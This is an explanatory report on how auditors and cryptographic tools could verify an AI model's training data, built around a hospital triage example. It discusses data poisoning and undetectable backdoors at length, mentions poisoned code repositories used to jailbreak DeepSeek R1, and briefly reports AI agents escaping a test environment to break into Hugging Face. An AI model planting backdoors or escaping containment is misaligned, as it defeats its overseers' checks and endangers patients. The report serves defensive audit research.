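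The estimates for the upper levels assume heavy investment soon after January 2026, partly in unfinished techniques such as proof of training, which is meant to show how a company produced a model. Practice at that date was far behind. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals, and they often had only a few weeks or days to work. Some found that the developer had updated the model halfway through the evaluation, which invalidated their earlier results. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. METR read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

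The levels measure how little an auditor has to rely on what the company says, so they suit some threats to a model's integrity better than others. AAL-3 is designed to deal with a provider that deceives the auditor, for example by secretly planting a behaviour in its own product. But a clerk who alters hospital records used for training deceives the provider too, and deep access then helps only if someone can recognise the altered records.

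### What an auditor could sign for the triage model

*Frontier AI Auditing* is about companies that build the most advanced models. It does not directly address those that fine-tune or deploy other companies' models, and the triage provider does both. The levels can still be adapted to the provider, and the wording of the conclusions shows what each extra degree of access would add.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks querying several versions of the model, reads the filtering procedure and interviews a few managers. The signed conclusion might read: "We tested the model on 3,000 cases from hospitals outside the training archive and found no dangerous errors. We relied on the provider's account of how it chose and filtered its data." The auditor measured the result in the first sentence, but the hospital can tell from the second that nobody outside the company has looked at the records.

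An AAL-2 audit takes several months. The auditor repeats some of the provider's tests, interviews the clinicians who reviewed flagged records, and sees part of the archive. The auditor might conclude: "We repeated the provider's evaluation and obtained the same results. We compared 500 randomly chosen training records with the hospitals' files and found no differences. We did not examine the remaining records."

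This would probably expose what the clinician did on Friday afternoon, but it is weak evidence against poisoning. If the archive holds 50,000 records and an attacker has altered 50, a random sample of 500 will miss all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. And if the attacker changed the hospital's file before the provider copied it, the two versions will match even when the sample includes an altered record. To detect this, the auditor would need the hospital's edit history, which belongs to a different organisation.

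At AAL-3, the auditor has access for years to the weights, all the hospital records and the training logs, and could reach a much broader conclusion: "For two years we have examined every released version and the records used to train it. We found no undisclosed training run. Our tests of the model's internal activity, listed in the annex, found no planted behaviour. We did not examine the web text used to train the underlying language model."

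The last sentence leaves a large gap, because the provider never held that text. Brundage and his co-authors accept that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The supplier would therefore need its own audit, and a small medical-software company doesn't have the bargaining power to demand one.

### What laws and pledges require

Such an audit is most likely to result from rules and promises aimed at the largest developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must obtain independent external evaluations, including after release, at least where they can find qualified assessors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. If the triage provider's supplier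 has signed, someone outside the company should be evaluating the language model, but evaluating what a model can do does not involve searching its training data.

Illinois has gone further. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually.

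The audit is closer to the first view than to the second. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls ensure that it does. The Act also requires the developer to publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the framework's subjects as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluation and the company's own use of its models. Cybersecurity could well include tampering and the theft of weights. Whether an auditor looks for poisoned training data will probably depend on what the developer commits to in its framework.

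Legislators also argued about who would be qualified to audit. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, as saying that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who may audit and how auditors must protect proprietary information. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements about safety.

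Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's frontier law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition did not cover a serious breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

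The outside investigation that followed shows how little access a developer may grant even after a public failure. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report. The investigation was shorter than the few weeks an AAL-1 audit takes, though it examined one incident rather than a whole company. Brundage and his co-authors had hoped that AAL-2 would be feasible by then.

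In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep that promise without showing anyone its training data.

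Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. This comes closest to the continuing access proposed in the second view, but the pledges did not specify what the evaluators may see or whom they will report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still called auditors' authority unresolved.

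An early dispute concerned the staff whom evaluators would need to interview. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An auditor who depends on interviews to learn whether practice matches policy will learn little from staff who are afraid to talk. The Illinois law may help a little, since it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

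### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Companies resist deep access mainly because they fear leaks. Weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a triage archive also contains patients' medical histories. Each copy given to an auditor is another that could be stolen.

Auditors can do much of their work without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor runs white-box tests on the developer's servers while the weights stay there. Alternatively, the auditor writes tests against a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. None of these arrangements is completely secure, because some test results would allow an auditor to reconstruct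 weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also observe that employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors under contract.

More ambitious technical protection is at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the auditor's questions from the company and the company's model from the auditor, but only on small systems outside commercial use. For the triage provider, a locked room and a confidentiality agreement are probably enough, since a foreign state would be less interested in its weights than in its supplier's.

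Cost is a harder problem for a company of that size. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper levels several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty. These estimates are for frontier developers, and an audit of one triage model should cost less. If 200 products rely on one language model, they can also split the cost of auditing it, so a $1 million audit comes to $5,000 per product. But the triage provider would still have to pay for an examination of its own hospital records, which no other product shares.

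Funding would not immediately produce the auditors needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, with METR employing between 21 and 50 and the UK institute more than 100 technical staff. There are far more conventional security auditors, but fewer people know how to assess threats specific to machine learning. The paper proposes accreditation, extra training for academic researchers, and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists. These measures could fairly quickly increase the number of people who can run standard tests. A search for altered triage records also needs emergency clinicians, who are scarce for other reasons.

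### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants next year's contract, or early access to next year's model, has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Many AI assessors are small, so a single developer's contract can matter even more to them. Some of their experts also hold shares in the companies they assess, or may later want jobs there.

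Brundage and his co-authors borrow several safeguards from financial auditing. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the company, people should wait before moving between auditor and developer, and audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting and disclose the terms of their contracts. A limit on the share of fees from any one client is difficult to transfer because there are few frontier developers. Outside AI, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to independence, and an auditor with fewer than ten clients of equal size cannot stay below 10 per cent.

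At AAL-3 they would therefore forbid any payment by the audited company. The money might come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers have the clearest interest in an accurate audit, since they pay if the auditor misses something. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to both inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. A careless inspection could cost the association money. An insurer that covers hospitals against patients' claims would be in much the same position with triage software.

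Insurers do not yet have the AI loss records they would need to judge what an audit is worth, and some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds little evidence on how well any of the alternatives works and recommends none of them, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026. In October 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators, CNBC still listed the evaluators' funding among the unanswered questions.

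## The third view: replace the provider's word with cryptographic evidence

An auditor with deep access still depends on the employees who answer questions and on whoever pays the fee. People who hold the third view want evidence that depends less on people. The provider would create records that it could not forge or later change without detection, and an assessor would check them by computation. A hospital, a regulator or a rival auditor could repeat the check and get the same answer, so it would matter much less who paid for the first check.

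The case for cryptographic evidence is strongest for past events. If the triage provider trained its model in March, by October it can backdate a document, edit a log or leave an awkward dataset off its list, and a conscientious auditor may never notice. A cryptographic record made in March reduces the number of false accounts that would be consistent with the evidence. The least demanding records commit the provider only to the contents of a dataset. The most ambitious would prove that a particular dataset, and nothing else, produced a particular set of weights, which is still impractical for the full training of a large language model.

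### Committing to a dataset before training

A provider could publish a single hash of its whole dataset, but checking one document against it would require all the others. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes that requirement. The provider hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one value, the root, is left. Changing even a comma in one document changes that document's hash, the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root. A provider that publishes the root before training has therefore committed itself to every document without showing any of them.

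Suppose the supplier of the language model has collected 260 million documents. Since 2²⁸ is about 268 million, the pairing takes 28 rounds. To prove that one document belongs to the dataset, the supplier provides the document and 28 hashes, one for each round. The assessor hashes the document, joins the result to the first of the 28 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. The final value should equal the published root. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so all 28 take 896 bytes. For a triage archive of 50,000 records, 16 hashes are enough.

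*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a hash tree because it lets a provider reveal only the data that a verifier needs. A hash tree would also make an auditor's sampling more reliable. If the triage provider had published the tree's root hash before its AAL-2 audit, the auditor could have chosen the 500 sample records by picking positions in the tree. The provider could not then have substituted cleaner records, because their hashes would not have produced the published root.

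A patient record that contains only an age, a complaint and a category has few possible values, so an outsider who saw its hash could hash every possibility until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. Very large datasets also take a long time to hash. A machine that hashes a gigabyte per second needs more than eleven days for a petabyte, though many machines can share the work. *TAIBOM* suggests saving time by signing only a sample of the blocks, but someone could then change a block outside the sample without anyone noticing.

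A root shows that the provider had certain documents by a certain date, but not that it trained on all of them or only on them. A provider that commits to 50,000 clean records but trains on those and 1,000 others will pass every inclusion check. An ordinary tree also offers no quick way to show that a given document is missing. If the provider sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can point to the two neighbours between which the missing hash would fall. This rules out only exact copies of the document, because adding a single space to a poisoned web page changes its hash.

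### Signed records of how a model was made

A digital signature, unlike a hash, identifies who made it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a tool that does this for models. It hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. A hospital that downloads the triage model can then check that it has the files the provider released, even if it does not trust the download site. It cannot tell from the signature whether the model was already poisoned when the provider signed it.

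A signature on the finished files also does not show how the provider made them. An AI bill of materials is meant to fill that gap by listing the datasets, code, settings and base models behind a model, but its value depends on who writes it. The tool ALOHA, for example, compiles these lists from the information on Hugging Face about models already uploaded there. As *AIBoMGen* points out, such a tool never observes the training, so it cannot detect a preparation step that the developer did not mention.

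AIBoMGen has the training platform write the inventory while the training runs. The provider uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run its own code on the platform's machines. The platform hashes these inputs and records the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the software environment. It adds hashes of the trained model, its performance figures and the logs. It then signs the whole inventory with its key, so the signature check will fail if the provider later removes a dataset from the list.

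A verifier can then make any of four checks. The first covers the signature on the full inventory together with the underlying record of the training job, and the second covers only that record. In the third, the verifier uploads a single file, such as the dataset, to see whether its hash matches the record. In the fourth, the platform recomputes the hashes of everything in its storage, which would expose a later change to any file.

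The platform produces the inventory quickly. In tests on one machine with a consumer graphics card, it took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. A much larger dataset would take longer to hash, but probably still very little time compared with training on it.

The ban on the provider's own code is a more serious limitation. A provider that could run any program on the platform could falsify the record, so the platform accepts only workflows that its operators have vetted. These are currently classification and regression tasks on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. The triage provider fine-tunes a language model, so it could not use the platform as it stands. The platform's developers call it a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back a full version. Such backing would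 help because the verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform. One key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could sign false ones.

*TAIBOM* covers the common case where one organisation collects the data, another trains the model and a third runs it. Every dataset, piece of code, settings file and set of weights has a record with its own version number and signed hash, and each record links to the records of the items used to make it. A hospital could follow these links from the software on its server to the weights, and then to the provider's dataset. The provider can also follow them in the other direction, for example to find every model it trained with a code library that turns out to have a security flaw.

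The design is general enough to cover large language models, but the paper gives no measurements of the extra time or storage it needs. The paper also warns that "trusted" does not mean "secure". The links are only as reliable as the organisations that supply the data and hold the signing keys.

### Repeating part of the training

Signatures on a dataset and a model do not show that the provider trained the model on that dataset, unless someone trustworthy observed the training. An assessor could retrain the model on the same data, but this would cost as much as the original training and would not produce identical weights, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes repeating only a small part of the training.

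Training makes many small updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of examples. Under proof-of-learning, the provider saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It also logs its settings, which examples it used between checkpoints, and a hash of those examples. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the updates that lead to the next, and accepts them if the result is close enough to the checkpoint the provider saved. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a faked log is likely to contain some unusually large ones.

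The provider can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, and the hashes in the log prevent the provider from inventing suitable examples later. The provider's main burden is storage. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes about model ownership. A thief who copied the weights would have no training log, and they argued that faking one would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later found that this was wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, they produced fake logs that passed verification and took a fraction of the computation that earlier fakes needed. Verification has to allow for hardware noise, but nobody understands that noise well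 enough to set a tolerance that accepts every honest log and rejects every false one. The verifier also repeats only some of the training updates, and a cheat can influence which ones it picks. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

A certificate for training data would need even more than Jia and colleagues set out to provide. A thief gains nothing from a fake log that costs more than training the model, but a provider that wants to hide some of the data it trained on might pay the extra cost.

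Choi and colleagues designed their method with that provider in mind. The provider gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints, which the verifier must keep secret. Before training, the provider must also hash all its examples and compute a random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the provider later replaces even one example in the declared dataset, it gets a different seed and a completely different order, which will not match the checkpoints it saved.

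The verifier can test the fit because a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss of *W* on texts kept out of training) − (loss of *W* on *d*).

On average, this value is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, and then declines. If the provider claims to have used certain documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, memorisation of those documents should jump at the tenth. The effect appears in individual examples, so the verifier can test a random 1 per cent of the data. Testing this sample and checking the seed together add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used for the original training.

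Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved 18 checkpoints. They also found the memorisation effect in published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. They simulated several ways of cheating. When they joined two training runs and presented them as one, the checkpoints after the join showed no memorisation of the data from before it. When they secretly left out 5 per cent of the data in a segment (the stretch between two checkpoints), the tests could distinguish that segment from an honest one.

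Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the verifier cannot test whether the model memorized documents that the verifier does not have. It has to repeat segments of the training instead. Suppose a run has 18 equal segments and repeating a segment always exposes any addition in it. A verifier that repeats three segments at random uses a sixth of the original training compute. It will detect the secret data about 90 per cent of the time if the provider spread it over nine segments, but will miss it 83 per cent of the time if it is all in one.

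A large addition to a single segment usually changes the weights enough to alert the verifier to that segment, but a small one may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore cannot detect planted backdoors, and in an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one. So the method could confirm that the triage provider used roughly the hospital records it declared, but could not rule out a few hundred undeclared ones.

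It also does not work for reinforcement learning, a common later stage of language model training, because nobody knows the data for that stage in advance. There is little sign that anyone has overcome these limits in practice. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still described repeatable training runs as a subject for research and warned that recording every update in full would probably create major storage problems.

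### Proving the training without revealing it

A provider has to hand over its data and weights to let someone repeat its training. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training. The provider commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that it correctly trained the model on the dataset. The triage provider could give such a proof to anyone without the patients' notes leaving its servers.

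Training is arithmetic, so the provider can express it as a very long list of equations. The assessor has to check whether they all hold without seeing the numbers or redoing the calculations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) uses a standard tool called the sumcheck protocol, which turns a claim about a huge table of numbers into a claim about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. In each round, the assessor picks a point at random from a set of *N*, so a false claim survives the round with a probability of at most *d*/*N*, which is practically zero because *N* is so large. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the table, and a billion entries need only about 30. At the end, the assessor has a few values left to check.

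This works for sums and products. For other functions, such as the one that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, the provider proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.

This approach requires little work from the assessor but an enormous amount from the provider. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that the system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 experiment, would take more than six months to prove. A related proof, that the provider used a privacy-protecting training method, can take around 100 hours even for a small set of images. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step is impractical for large language models with current techniques.

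Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, because it is much shorter and can leave most of the model unchanged. In the widely used LoRA method, the provider freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Liao and colleagues built a system that proves each step, including how the model makes predictions, calculates corrections and updates the new weights. They tested it on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights.

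Their system comes closest of all this research to what the triage provider does. It could let the provider prove that it ran the fine-tuning correctly without disclosing the hospital records. An assessor would still need to confirm that the records used in the proof were the ones used to compute the published root. The proof would also start from the supplier's finished language model, so it would not cover anything planted in that model.

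With zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues prove how well a model performs. The name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the proof does not cover training. The auditor first chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores, and the provider commits to its weights. Because the auditor reveals the test cases only after this commitment, the provider cannot adjust the model to suit them. The provider then runs the model on the test cases and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score.

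A proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in less than half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. At the largest model's speed, a separate proof for each of the 3,000 triage cases would take the provider about four and a half days.

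A hospital could rely on such a score without trusting the provider or the auditor's access to the model. But the score measures the model, and the proof does not establish which data the provider trained it on. At most, an unusually low loss on one suspect document would suggest that the model was trained on it.

| Method | What the provider reveals | What the verifier does | Cost | Largest model shown |
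|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Checkpoints, settings and the order of the data; examples on request | Repeats the largest updates | Storage of all checkpoints, plus the repeated updates | Small image classifiers |
| Choi and colleagues | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | Checks the seed, tests memorisation on 1 per cent of the data, repeats suspicious segments | 1.3 per cent of training compute, plus the repeated segments | 124 million weights for most simulated cheating; 1 billion for memorisation |
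| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Commitments to the data and the model | Checks a proof of the training | About 15 minutes of proving per training step | VGG-11, an image classifier |
| Liao and colleagues | Commitments and a proof, but no data or weights | Checks a proof of the fine-tuning steps | Grows with the number of steps | 13 billion weights |
| Liang and colleagues | A commitment to the weights, and the score | Chooses the test cases and checks a proof of the score | 131 seconds of proving for the main operations; under half a second to check | 13 billion weights |

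### Hardware that signs what it ran

A provider can avoid most of this mathematics by training on hardware that produces a signed record of the software it ran. Some processors have a protected enclave, an area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. An assessor who has read the code can compute the same hash and check the signature. If the program also hashes the training data and the finished weights, the signed record connects the code, data and weights.

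*AIBoMGen* describes several systems of this sort. AICert uses a security chip that records which software a computer loaded when it started. It ties the training settings, the hashes of the dataset and the resulting weights together in one proof. It supports fine-tuning inside a fixed software package, so the triage provider could in principle use it, though it gives only a coarse view of what happens during the run. Atlas uses Intel's enclave technology and enters the steps of training and later use in a permanent public log. (Similar hardware can attest which model is answering a hospital's queries.)

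An enclave can also host an audit. The provider and the auditor first agree on the program that will run the tests. The provider then loads its model, and the auditor loads the test cases. The enclave signs the results, and neither side sees what the other loaded. Laminator, another of the systems, already produces signed statements about a model's training, behaviour and statistical properties in this way. For triage software, the advantage over a zero-knowledge proof is that the auditor's 3,000 cases stay secret, so the auditor could use them again next year. The protocol of Liang and colleagues shows them to the provider.

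Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, including Intel's, so a signed record is strong evidence but not proof. The assessor also has to trust the manufacturer that issued the key. The first version of AIBoMGen does not use enclaves because of their cost and dependence on particular chips, so verifiers have to trust the platform's operator instead. Its developers hope to add enclaves later so that providers can safely run their own code.

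Advocates of deep access also want these tools. Better cryptographic evidence would give auditors working at the two highest levels defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* more to rely on than a company's cooperation.

### The charge that a signature can't make data safe

Suppose that all these methods worked perfectly, and the supplier committed to its 260 million documents, trained the language model in an enclave and published a flawless proof. If an attacker had put poisoned pages on the web before the supplier collected them, the hash tree would include those pages, and each would have a valid proof of inclusion. Critics of the third view conclude that provenance establishes where data came from but not whether they are harmful.

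Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. A signed inventory of R1's training data could have listed those repositories accurately without showing that they contained malicious text. AIBoMGen's developers acknowledge that their platform has the same limitation. It checks that a dataset has the right format, so a poisoned dataset in the right format will pass.

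Supporters reply that provenance narrows down who could have altered the data, and when. This could help with the alterations that the AAL-2 auditor had no way to detect, made in the hospital's own files before the provider copied them. If the hospital's software signed each record when the clinician closed the case, a clerk who changed the category a year later would invalidate the signature. A clinician could still enter a false category on the day, but the provider would know that the culprit was working at that hospital on that date or had obtained its signing key. That leaves far fewer suspects than everyone who has ever been able to edit the archive.

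Provenance also helps after a model has been poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log every filter and change they apply to their data, so that investigators can find the step at which the poison entered. If another model generated some of the text, the log should name that model. People who defend certifying procedures and records make a similar argument for ordinary logs, but a provider can rewrite a log after a scandal breaks unless it published the log's root hash beforehand. The provider must still keep the data, since nobody can reconstruct a deleted record from its hash.

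If one hospital's records turn out to be poisoned, the links in a bill of materials identify every model trained on them, but those models still carry valid signatures. *TAIBOM* does not explain how to withdraw them and rebuild the chain, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to base certificates on these signatures.

The reply is much more convincing for hospital records than for web text. The triage provider deals with a limited number of hospitals, and each can say who was able to edit its files. The supplier of the language model has millions of web addresses. An investigator who knows the address of a poisoned page and exactly when the supplier downloaded it may still not know who wrote it, particularly if the site lets anyone post under a false name.

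## The fourth view: no assessment can certify that nothing is hidden

Suppose the triage provider gave an assessor everything the other three views ask for: orderly records, two years of access to the weights, and a cryptographic proof that it ran the fine-tuning as declared. People who hold the fourth view would still refuse to sign a statement that the model hides nothing. They cite a 2022 proof that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, and past cases in which certifiers approved dangerous products when the manufacturer set out to deceive them.

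### What the theorem rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank tests the classifier on its own cases and finds it accurate, but the contractor who trained it can secretly get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application. A dishonest contractor could do the same to a triage model and move any patient down a category by slightly rewording the note.

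"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Take any program *T* that examines a model, answers "backdoored" or "clean", and finishes in a feasible time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program, the difference

Pr[*T* answers "backdoored" on a backdoored model] − Pr[*T* answers "backdoored" on an honest model]

is negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the attacker's secret key gets longer. A test that flags 90 per cent of the backdoored models would therefore flag about 90 per cent of the honest ones too. This applies to tests that nobody has invented yet as well as to existing ones.

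The black-box result applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, a tester who can only send queries cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who sees the attacker use the backdoor still cannot use it on a new input without the key. The attacker can also make the backdoor survive further training. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this kind of backdoor from someone who reads the weights. An auditor with white-box access might notice something odd in the model, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

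The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. The tester receives the weights, the architecture and the training data, and still cannot tell a backdoored model from one trained honestly. The proof covers two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer that starts from random features. For random Fourier feature networks, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

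In both white-box cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A provider could therefore give a truthful cryptographic proof that it used the declared data and algorithm, and the model could still have a backdoor. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, perhaps by having the verifier supply them. Computing the random seed from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, would at least give the provider much less freedom to choose the random numbers.

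### How far the white-box result reaches

The triage model is a language model whose many layers are all trained, so the white-box proof does not cover it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training then adjusted the random features. Quanta Magazine (2023) described the focus on relatively simple models as one trade-off made for mathematical rigour.

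*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to deeper networks. The result applies when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, no test for the backdoor can beat guessing by more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, that is about a tenth.

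This backdoor lets the key holder take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. In a system that reads numerical measurements, an attacker could use it to make an abnormal record pass for a normal one. But a commercial language model learns its first layer in training, so it falls outside this proof too. Other researchers have extended the white-box result to some language models using program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

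They also report that, in the lattice version of the 2022 backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find small changes to an input that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's own. So the key gives the attacker no real advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

The black-box result therefore matters more to an assessor. It applies to the triage model, so an assessor cannot certify from queries alone that the model has no backdoor. Existing proofs don't show whether an assessor who can read the weights of a large language model could find a backdoor by searching it.

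### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs first.

Their method comes from an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of sums, scattered at random, and 17 + 25 may be one of them. The user picks a random number *u*, uses the calculator to work out 17 + *u* and 25 − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. There is at most about a 45 per cent chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. The user never enters the original sum, so it does not matter if someone tampered with the calculator's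 answer to it.

The trick works because addition has a regular structure. The 2024 paper extends it to tasks whose true answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain other simple rules such as shallow decision trees. A triage score that added up weighted vital signs might qualify. The defender needs only query access to the model and makes no assumption about it that the defender cannot check. But the method depends on the structure of the true answers, and *Lecture 17*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lists whether free text has enough structure as an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

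Randomised smoothing needs less structure. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies get that answer, no change to the input smaller than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 2 and *p* = 97.7 per cent, *R* is about 4. This holds for any model, backdoored or not. However, an attacker may be able to change the input by more than *R*. As Alam and Saalmann explain, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, and smoothing then gives a stable but wrong answer. It also suits blood pressure readings better than a nurse's sentences, which have no obvious equivalent of a small random change.

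### When a defender can catch the trigger

A hospital may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can recognise the trigger in an incoming input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses an honest model and the kind of inputs it will receive. The trigger is then drawn at random from those inputs. The attacker builds an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

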